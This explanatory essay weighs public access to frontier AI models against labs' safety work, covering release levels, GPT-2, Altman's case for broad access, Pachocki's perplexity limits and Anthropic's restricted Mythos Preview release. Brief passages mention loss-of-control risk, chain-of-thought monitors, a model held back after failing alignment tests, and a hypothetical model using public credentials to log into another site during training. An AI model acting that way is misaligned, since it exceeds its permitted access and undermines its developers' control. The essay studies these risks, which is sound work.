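# Public access to powerful AI and the safety work of frontier labs: whether the two conflict

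## What access and safety teams mean, and how the dispute began

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. When a lab finishes a model, it has to decide whether to keep it for its own staff, offer it to chosen organisations, open it to anyone with an account, or publish it for anyone to copy. The labs also employ safety teams, who test models for danger, build safeguards, study alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) and advise on release. Some public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do the same kind of work from outside the labs.

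People disagree about whether public access to powerful AI conflicts with labs' safety work. OpenAI has mostly argued that the public should be able to use the most capable models and that safety improves when they do. Anthropic has defended limiting some models to vetted users while specialists work on the dangers. Others want labs to publish their models outright, so that no company decides who gets them. Much of the dispute predates the products it now concerns, and part of it arises because people use "open" and "access" to mean different things.

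### The forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which Irene Solaiman wrote at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (which lets other programs send requests to a model), downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, but the harder it is for its developer to control the risks.

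A hypothetical language model called Kestrel is unusually good at finding security holes in software. This skill is as useful to a hospital's IT department as to someone who wants to break into the hospital's network.

At first Kestrel exists only inside the company. This is the fully closed level, and at its extreme only a small group within the lab knows the system exists. The lab may already be using Kestrel to write and check its own code, which is internal deployment and needs no release. The developer can log every request, retrain the model or switch it off. Nobody outside the company can check what it does, and Solaiman warns that the samples a lab chooses to show may be cherry-picked.

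In a restricted release, the lab might let a few dozen software firms use Kestrel to repair their own products. Anthropic chose this kind of release for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Solaiman calls the selection of users "gating" and treats it as a separate choice from where the model runs. If Kestrel stays on the lab's servers, the lab can watch how each firm uses it and cut off a firm that breaks the terms, though it can't detect every shared screen or borrowed password. If the lab sends out the model itself, gating becomes unreliable because a recipient can forward the files, but Solaiman still considers it a barrier worth having. A variant called trusted access lets verified users make requests that the public version of the same model refuses.

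Hosted broad access means anyone can use Kestrel on general terms, free or paid, while it stays on the company's computers. A chat page reaches people with no technical skill but allows little research. An API lets outsiders run systematic tests and sometimes fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. In both cases, the developer can track accounts, limit requests and block risky uses. If someone finds a phrasing that gets Kestrel to write tools for breaking into computers, the lab can change the model for every user at once, but it cannot recall the tools Kestrel has already written. Hosting also doesn't keep everything about a model secret. Solaiman notes that the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

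Most of this control ends when a model has open weights. Weights are the learned numerical settings that make up a model, and anyone with Kestrel's weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Users can remove its content filters, and the developer has little way of knowing. A corrected version helps only where people choose to install it. Solaiman reserves the term "fully open" for releases that add everything else, including the training data. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, is one example.

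A lab can open Kestrel step by step, but it cannot close it again after publishing its files, because nobody can recall them. In staged release, the remaining level on Solaiman's list, the developer opens a system gradually and uses the intervals for research and monitoring. The developer can lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

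A model's openness is also a poor guide to how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a component from access to it, which also depends on resourcing, usability and utility. A village school without the necessary hardware could do nothing with Kestrel's weights but could do a lot with a free web page. Hosted access can therefore reach more of the general public than released weights, even though it leaves the company in control.

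### What a safety team does

Work on Kestrel would start well before launch. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, often starting from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. For Kestrel, the team might test whether the model can break into a realistic network unaided. It would then train the model to refuse requests for such attacks, build classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), and bring in outsiders for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. Finally, it would compare the results with release criteria the company had set beforehand.

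Outside testing alone can be a large undertaking. In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before launch. For several months they had snapshots of the model from different stages of training and safeguarding.

When a model is released, the safety team advises on how to provide access and limit use, and it publishes its findings. It then monitors accounts, follows public reports of abuse, fixes safeguards that fail, and applies what it learns to the next model.

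Only some of this work needs a model that the public does not yet have. Tests meant to inform the decision to release a model have to happen before release, as does the refusal training that ships with it. Comparing early snapshots, or checking a model that the lab uses only internally, requires access to models the lab has not released. But researchers can often use a model already on the market to study how safeguards break or how alignment methods behave, and they can study how people really misuse a chatbot only if people are using one. Solaiman similarly argues that audits have to happen both before and after deployment, because some effects may not be detectable in advance. A safety team's need for early access is thus a good argument for delaying release, but keeping the public out once the tests are done requires a further argument, usually about misuse.

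### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

People who say that broad access conflicts with safety work may be thinking of misuse. Broader access means more users with bad intentions. If Kestrel can help a burglar, for example, a wider release makes that help available to more burglars. How serious this risk is depends on how well safeguards hold, how much the model adds to what a criminal could already do, and how soon a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

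Another complaint is that public access competes with safety work for resources. Running a product for millions of people takes engineers, computing power and management attention, and a launch date limits testing. This conflict could exist even if nobody misused Kestrel, and it would persist under a restricted release if the chosen customers were demanding enough. But public sales may also pay for the safety team.

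The remaining conflict is about power, because whoever decides that Kestrel is too dangerous for the public also decides who gets it, and that is usually the company that built it. Solaiman treats the tension between spreading power through openness and containing risk through closedness as central to the subject. Researchers at Stanford proposed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives a model early. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they share unflattering results. A board would remove that worry, but its members would still be gatekeepers.

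Evidence about one of these conflicts does not settle the others. A lab could show that restricting Kestrel prevents break-ins and still not answer the objection that it should not be the one deciding who gets access. It could also show that its public product pays for its safety team without showing that the product is safe.

### The early argument about openness

OpenAI was founded in response to the worry about power. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. His email is the first in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two became co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised to encourage researchers to publish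 their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

The announcement's best-known sentence exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website today, it calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, posted a copy on the day of the announcement in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reads "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the website with the same ending. The shorter wording was already in circulation within a week, so the missing "safely" does not fit well with the idea that OpenAI quietly dropped its caution as it grew.

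Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) was the first long attack on OpenAI's founding idea. The blogger Scott Alexander published it six days after OpenAI was announced, in response to an interview with Sam Altman. The journalist Steven Levy had asked whether open AI would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, most of them used by decent people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check, and that a single overwhelmingly powerful AI was the greater danger.

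Alexander thought the villain to fear was instead a careless developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Good can win only with an advantage, which publication would give away. The most careless developer then sets the pace. The argument also depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to far more than human ability within weeks or months, which would leave no period in which many people hold roughly equal AIs. The second is that control is difficult, so a developer needs time to test a weaker system before anyone runs a stronger one. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control easy, openness stops a single owner from gaining too much power, but he did not think this benefit was worth the risk if those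 conditions turned out not to hold.

OpenAI's founders received the essay by email, with a request for their counter-arguments. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, largely conceded the point. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware (Willison, 2024). He added that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was acceptable "to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

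OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing the company, so it is one litigant's choice of evidence. The body of the post also cuts off the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Even so, the exchange shows that at least two founders accepted within weeks of the launch that openness about research would be temporary. OpenAI's public language moved in the same direction. The announcement had referred to distributing AI, but an early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, referred to distributing the benefits of advanced AI.

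The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its first careful treatment in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. By openness he meant mainly the release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and scientific ideas. He separated the control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) from the political problem (getting the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good). He thought openness would probably help with part of the political problem, because it makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the gains. His main worry about control was that openness would shrink the leads developers have over their competitors. If a safety mechanism takes six months of extra work after the AI itself is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead has to skip it or lose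 the lead to someone less careful.

Bostrom also argued that outsiders might make AI safer. He thought people could deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because abilities provide more objective feedback, so outside scrutiny should help safety work more than work on abilities. He thought openness about safety techniques was good almost without qualification. The plan Sutskever had described privately, to start open and close later, would bring the early benefits with little sacrifice, Bostrom wrote, but an organization that can reverse its policy of openness has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI.

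The debate in these years was about publishing research and code. It hardly covered models that millions of people use through a company's website without having a copy. Its arguments therefore apply more directly to open weights than to hosted access.

### GPT-2

The first real test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a 117-million-parameter version and withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and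 acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research. It released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the intervals between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as model sizes increased.

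Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* called the decision to withhold the full model justified, arguing that AI research needs a habit of considering misuse before release. A few other developers also withheld models. According to the timeline in OpenAI's six-month follow-up, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. Solaiman's chronology of releases up to 2022 shows limited access to language models becoming more common after GPT-2.

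By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know about every threat and that misuse would become more likely if outputs became more reliable and coherent.

OpenAI now treats the GPT-2 episode as excessive caution from which it learned. In its safety statement of early 2025, the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single discontinuous moment. On that view, the way to practise for the moment was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had treated GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from public use of the current one, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced but says it led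 to the discovery of this method.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. The 2019 documents fit poorly with the newer account. The dangers they list are ordinary, such as spam and fake news, and do not include a sudden leap to AGI. The May update described staged release as a way to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects after each stage, which sounds much like iterative deployment.

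Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people would respond too late to a real danger if they remembered GPT-2 only as the time OpenAI looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. The absence of visible misuse in 2019 is decent evidence about the risks of a model that needed a few tries to produce a good sample, but much weaker evidence about the risks of a model like Kestrel. OpenAI has not treated the lesson as permanent either. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

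## The case for broad access, as OpenAI argues it

OpenAI's current case for broad access comes mainly from its chief executive, Sam Altman. He set it out in *Our principles* in April 2026 and defended it over the following months on the podcasts Relentless and David Senra and in an interview with Decoded, Politico's technology newsletter. He makes four claims: ordinary people should hold the power AI gives, they will do much more good than harm with it, society learns to cope with AI by using it, and trading liberty for safety loses in the long run. Altman makes an exception for catastrophes, and much of the case depends on how broad that exception is.

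### Power in many hands

Altman describes two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. He thinks the second is much better, and he wants OpenAI to get "truly general AI" to as much of the public as it can. The free version of ChatGPT is part of this plan. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) writes that it offers ChatGPT free because everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over.

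Altman has worried about concentrated power for years, to varying degrees. In a 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that billions of people each becoming more capable scared him much less than a few people becoming far more powerful. He no longer expected a radical concentration of power, he said, because so many people were using chatbots. By the summer of 2026 he sounded more worried. He said on Relentless that the current fight was over "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", according to News Anyway.

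Altman treats concentrated power as one of two ways AI could go badly wrong. The other is loss of control, in which humans hand over the future to systems much more capable than themselves and cannot get it back. He described both on Raj Shamani's podcast, according to TechRadar's *We can't get it back*, and said the world would be better off with several competing AI efforts. He suggested to Senra that fear of losing control could itself lead to concentrated power. He said some people are so nervous about the risks that they feel a need to protect the world and would give up a lot of liberty to do it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

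Altman, then, sees restricting access as a danger in its own right. He also asks who gains power if a lab holds a model back, whereas someone who treats restriction as the cautious default asks only whether release is safe enough.

Altman's argument works best against a permanent monopoly. In the Decoded interview he discussed people who think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should keep it and distribute the benefits. He could see why they thought so, but called the arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. Suppose the lab that built Kestrel, the hypothetical model that finds security holes, gives it to forty software firms for six months and then to everyone. That lab takes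 some power for itself, but much less than the single lab Altman described. To count against a temporary restriction like this, his argument must also show that such restrictions tend to become permanent, or that six months is long enough to do damage.

### Accepting some harm

Altman told Decoded that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people having agency. He said he would reject a deal that guaranteed no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quoted him calling this a "lighter-touch" approach and accepting that bad things will happen while "society figures out the resilience".

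The deal Altman rejects is extreme. Hardly anyone proposes to eliminate every scam, and a government that tried would have to shut down email too. A more realistic choice is between releasing a model to everyone immediately and releasing it later or without some features. Altman's estimate of the balance between good and bad still matters, but only the benefits people would lose by waiting count in favour of immediate release.

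On Relentless, Altman claimed that whenever humanity has traded liberty for safety, the result has been "a long-term net loss". Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Driving licences and prescription-only medicines restrict liberty for safety, and few people would call them a mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told Carlson it isn't in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people build bioweapons, so he accepts at least one such trade himself. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Emergency restrictions often outlast the emergency, and the people who administer them gain an interest in keeping them, so whoever proposes one should have to justify it and say when it will end.

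*Our principles* is more cautious than the interviews. Altman writes there that OpenAI should give users very broad latitude, but that minimising harm will mean "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence arrives. This conflicts with the Relentless remark when a new ability appears and nobody yet knows how people will misuse it, because *Our principles* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a restriction, while the remark puts it on whoever wants to impose one.

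### Learning by using

OpenAI also argues that iterative deployment, a practice it traces back to GPT-2, makes society safer by giving people access. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that society needs to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it before moving on, and that this can't happen "in a vacuum". A school, for example, can't work out what homework is for in the age of chatbots until its pupils have them. A bank learns how cloned voices affect its telephone security partly from customers who have been fooled. If a lab kept its models secret for five years and then released the latest one, everyone would have to make all these adjustments at once.

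In the Decoded interview, Altman cited OpenAI's own record in support of broad access, saying that the company had pushed hardest to get AI tools to the public and that society had proved able to absorb them, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview. That record is good evidence about the models people have already used, but weaker evidence about a model with a new and dangerous ability, for the same reason that GPT-2's uneventful release was little evidence about its successors.

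The examples of resilience in *Our principles* don't clearly require broad access. One is using AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as models become better at cyberattacks. The other is developing "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", defences against a new disease that don't depend on knowing which germ will cause it. A lab could give Kestrel only to the volunteers who maintain open-source software until they had repaired their code. A government could pay for defences against pandemics without giving anyone a model. The argument for public access is more convincing for everyday matters such as schoolwork, office jobs and scams, where millions of people have to change their habits and no group of specialists can do it for them.

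Altman acknowledges that adaptation also takes time. He told Senra that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected much faster disruption, especially to software businesses. He had assumed that organisations would reinvent themselves almost as fast as models improved. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of his explanation, they first have to change their software, access to data and compliance procedures, and consider budgets and customer expectations. He welcomes the delay because it makes the transition smoother.

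But the same delay counts against iterative deployment. If a hospital takes two years to adapt to a model and a much stronger one comes out every six months, the model is four generations old by the time the hospital is ready for it. Releasing models in steps helps only if society has time to adjust between releases, and releasing each model as soon as it is ready doesn't provide that time. Providing it requires slowing the development of new models, or at least their release.

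### Catastrophes and limits on building

Altman told Decoded that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI". In Huxiu's version he is stricter, saying that people can bear limited harms that they understand, but a devastating catastrophe must not happen even once.

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse call for different remedies. A model could act against its developer's intentions during training or while the lab's own staff are using it, before any customer has access. Keeping the public out would do little to prevent this. Catastrophic misuse requires a user, so the exception for it has to limit access directly. OpenAI does this by training its models to refuse help with bioweapons and by keeping some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber features from the general public.

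This difference explains how Altman can argue for both broad access and limits on AI development without contradicting himself. The limits apply to how strong a model anyone builds, and the public gets wide use of any model below them. A limit that every lab agrees to also fits his worry about power better than a restricted release does, because a restricted release leaves one lab with a model that everyone else lacks.

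OpenAI supports some regulation of AI, although TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presented Altman's remarks to Senra as opposing government regulation of AI. In its agenda of June 2026, the company asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models. It also asks the centre to prioritise monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The company supports state laws in California and New York that require developers to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, but it wants a future federal law to replace state rules on the same risks.

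Altman wants these duties to apply only to frontier models. In Huxiu's account, he opposes testing requirements or licences for models one or two generations behind the best, even though he expects some bad things to happen as a result. Under this relative standard, a model could become exempt while remaining just as dangerous. If Kestrel could break into a hospital's network in 2026, the release of a better model in 2027 would not remove that ability. Exempting Kestrel would make sense only if the hospital had repaired its network by then. The proposal therefore relies on society adapting within one or two model generations, and Altman's own remarks about slow organisations give some reason to doubt that it will.

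Altman told Decoded that OpenAI had put the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on hold because the model did not pass the company's internal alignment evaluations. He said a new model has to be better than the last one at staying within its instructions, as well as more intelligent. He pointed out that such a system can read his private email, messages and all his work documents, and said he would not give it to users unless he was confident that it would respect limits.

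### Pachocki's proposal

The fullest OpenAI proposal for limiting development comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September 2026 he argued in an essay, *An Alien Mind*, that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

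A shared limit needs a shared measurement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages its negative logarithm over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

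A lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures from the post, which OpenAI measured on internal code it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and GPT-4 about 40%. At a score of about 0.76, or 47%, a later model began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%. These differences look small, and no one could have predicted from the score alone which abilities would appear at which level.

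Pachocki argued for hurrying because AI could contribute to fundamental advances in how labs train AI as soon as 2027, and those advances might come faster than improvements in monitoring. Altman endorsed the proposal and added that frontier developers should agree on how to evaluate models, and should red-team the safety case for each one by the time anyone first uses it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The first users could include a lab's own staff.

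The metric has problems, several of which Pachocki listed himself. Developers test on different data, a score doesn't translate directly into performance on tasks, and a model can gain ability by reasoning at length without its perplexity improving. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the initial stage. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, the limit would hardly have slowed OpenAI until GPT-5.3. Pachocki says limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", but they would then have to depend largely on the other measurements. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is worth tracking,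 and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores.

So far Pachocki has argued for having a limit, but he has not named a first one or a date on which it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he also did not settle who would check that developers were complying. The early reports did not mention any other lab agreeing. Publishing the scores does have a drawback for OpenAI, since Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

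### Does the good outweigh the bad?

When Altman says people will do orders of magnitude more good than bad, he could mean that good uses far outnumber bad ones or that their total benefit far exceeds the total harm. The numbers below illustrate the difference. They are invented, except for ChatGPT's weekly user count, which Huxiu reports is more than 1.2 billion.

Suppose 1.2 billion people each use a model 1,000 times a year, and a good use is worth 10 cents. Each user gains about $100 a year, for a total of about $120 billion. Suppose also that one use in every 1,000 is harmful and costs somebody $10. The 1.2 billion harmful uses a year would then cost $12 billion, leaving a net gain of about $108 billion. If these were the only harms, Altman would be right to refuse a deal that prevented all misuse by stopping everyone from using the model.

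Now add a 1% chance each year that one of those uses leads to a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected cost is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion a year

This is more than the $120 billion benefit, and it turns the net gain of $108 billion into an expected loss of $92 billion. Yet the ratio of good uses to bad ones barely changes, because the disaster adds at most one bad use to more than a trillion others, so counting uses can't show whether broad access is worth it. On these figures, broad access yields an expected net gain if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.54%. If each user gained $1,000 instead of $100, that threshold would rise to about 6%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened precisely enough to tell 0.54% from 6%.

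The example so far compares broad access with no access, but a lab usually faces a different choice. Suppose a restricted release keeps a quarter of the benefits and a quarter of the ordinary harms, for a net gain of $27 billion a year. That is $81 billion less than broad access would provide. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points, since 0.4% of $20 trillion is $80 billion. It might do so if the likely disaster is a pathogen that a member of the public designs with the model's help, but it might not reduce the risk at all if the likely disaster is a loss of control that begins inside the lab.

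Even $20 trillion may be too small a figure, because the worst case is hard to price. In an older interview, quoted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman described it as "lights out for all of us". Yearly risks also add up, so a 1% chance each year becomes about a 26% chance over thirty years. Altman's exception doesn't depend on these sums, because it treats catastrophe as something to rule out whatever the benefits. But every powerful model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so the exception needs a threshold, and *Our principles* doesn't give one.

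It also requires someone to recognise a catastrophe before it happens. A commentary published with Huxiu's version of the interview compares Altman's reasoning to venture capital, where he used to work. An investor can tolerate many failures because each loses at most the money invested. The harm from copyright disputes and false chatbot answers is similarly limited, unlike the harm from an irreversible loss of control. The commentary points out that it isn't clear at first how much harm a bad event could lead to. It gives the example of a model that, during training, uses publicly available credentials to log in to someone else's website. This could be a nuisance that an engineer fixes the same afternoon, or an early sign of a system that ignores limits.

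Altman's argument therefore depends heavily on the exception. Someone at Anthropic could accept all four of his claims and still want to keep Kestrel from the public, because they think Kestrel falls under the exception and he does not. They would then disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much a restriction would reduce that likelihood. Altman's remarks about liberty and agency can't resolve this disagreement, because they only address what to do about harms already judged to be ordinary.

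### Closed models, control and changes of mind

OpenAI argues for putting AI in people's hands, but the public can use the company's best models only through hosted access. News Anyway called this a "visible tension", since Altman's warning about concentrated power applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone. The article included no reply from OpenAI.

OpenAI can reply in part by pointing to what it has done. It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in 2025, and it signed an industry letter in 2026 that opposed restrictions on open weights. It can also point to how many people its free website reaches. Altman's preference for several competing labs helps its case too, because a user who dislikes one company's rules can move to another. But none of this gives the public access to the models that OpenAI has built and not released. Altman told Decoded that the best of these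 is far stronger than the best internal model at any Chinese company. OpenAI's staff can use it, while the public has something weaker. He has said that OpenAI will give outside testers the same access as its staff, which should make abuse of that advantage easier to spot but won't give the public access to the model.

A related objection is that hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT without having any say in what it refuses or when OpenAI withdraws a model. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Altman told Carlson that the company had consulted philosophers and ethicists about it, but that he and the board ultimately decide what goes in. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said, according to Fortune. He described the aim as a weighted average of humanity's moral views, though he and the board decide how to weight them.

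In *Our principles*, Altman accepts that access alone is not enough and writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. He has also said that OpenAI should defer to elected governments. While renegotiating the Pentagon's terms for using OpenAI's models in March 2026, he wrote that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as if they were more powerful than the government (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). This does answer the worry about unelected companies, but it is in tension with his warning on Relentless about a single government controlling AI. A government can both represent the public and be a lab's most powerful customer. *Our principles* includes no procedure by which a user or a country could overrule OpenAI about a model's behaviour, so for now the commitment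 to democratic decisions depends mostly on what legislatures choose to do.

The last of OpenAI's five principles, adaptability, raises doubts about how firm the other four are. Altman writes that he can imagine periods when the company has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Nick Bostrom questioned whether OpenAI's early openness was a credible promise, and the same doubt now applies to access. A person who builds a business on OpenAI's models has no guarantee that broad access to them will last.

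OpenAI replies that nobody can predict how AI will develop, so promising never to change course would be irresponsible. This is reasonable, and anyone who fears catastrophe should want OpenAI to keep that option. Altman promises to be open about "when, how, and why" the principles change, and he invites criticism of every decision. But hearing the reasons for a decision afterward is weaker protection than having a say in it. The company selling access would still judge whether a danger was serious enough to withdraw it, unless developers or governments agreed on limits like those Pachocki has proposed and someone outside the labs enforced them.

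## The case for restricted release, as Anthropic argues it

Altman's exception for catastrophes leaves each company to judge which of its models are too dangerous for the public. Anthropic made such a judgment on 7 April 2026, when it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and did not plan to make it generally available. It would instead give the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

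### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. That makes the dangerous ability hard to separate from the one that ordinary programmers would pay for. In a few weeks of testing, the company used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, and it wrote working attacks for many of them.

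Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The third example was in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

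In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it to withhold the model from general release. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require this restriction, so Anthropic was free to choose when to lift it.

Zvi Mowshowitz compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. He wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted on a general precaution because it didn't know what its model would do, whereas a public release of Mythos would have let anyone with a credit card attack essentially all the world's software. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in particular programs, while OpenAI in 2019 could only describe what a spammer might try.

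### Who received it, and what they found

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic expected them to scan their own and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure devices such as laptops, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

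Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

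The figure of 10,000 is for flaws found, and Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed. It wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the model found. The total averages about 200 per partner, which would take twenty weeks to clear if a partner's engineers could check and repair ten a week. Many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, which should speed this up, but someone still has to check that a patch to a bank's payment system, for example, doesn't interrupt payments.

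A larger figure from November covers more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed in Anthropic's own internal systems, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It does not measure repairs by Glasswing's partners.

### Why hold a model back?

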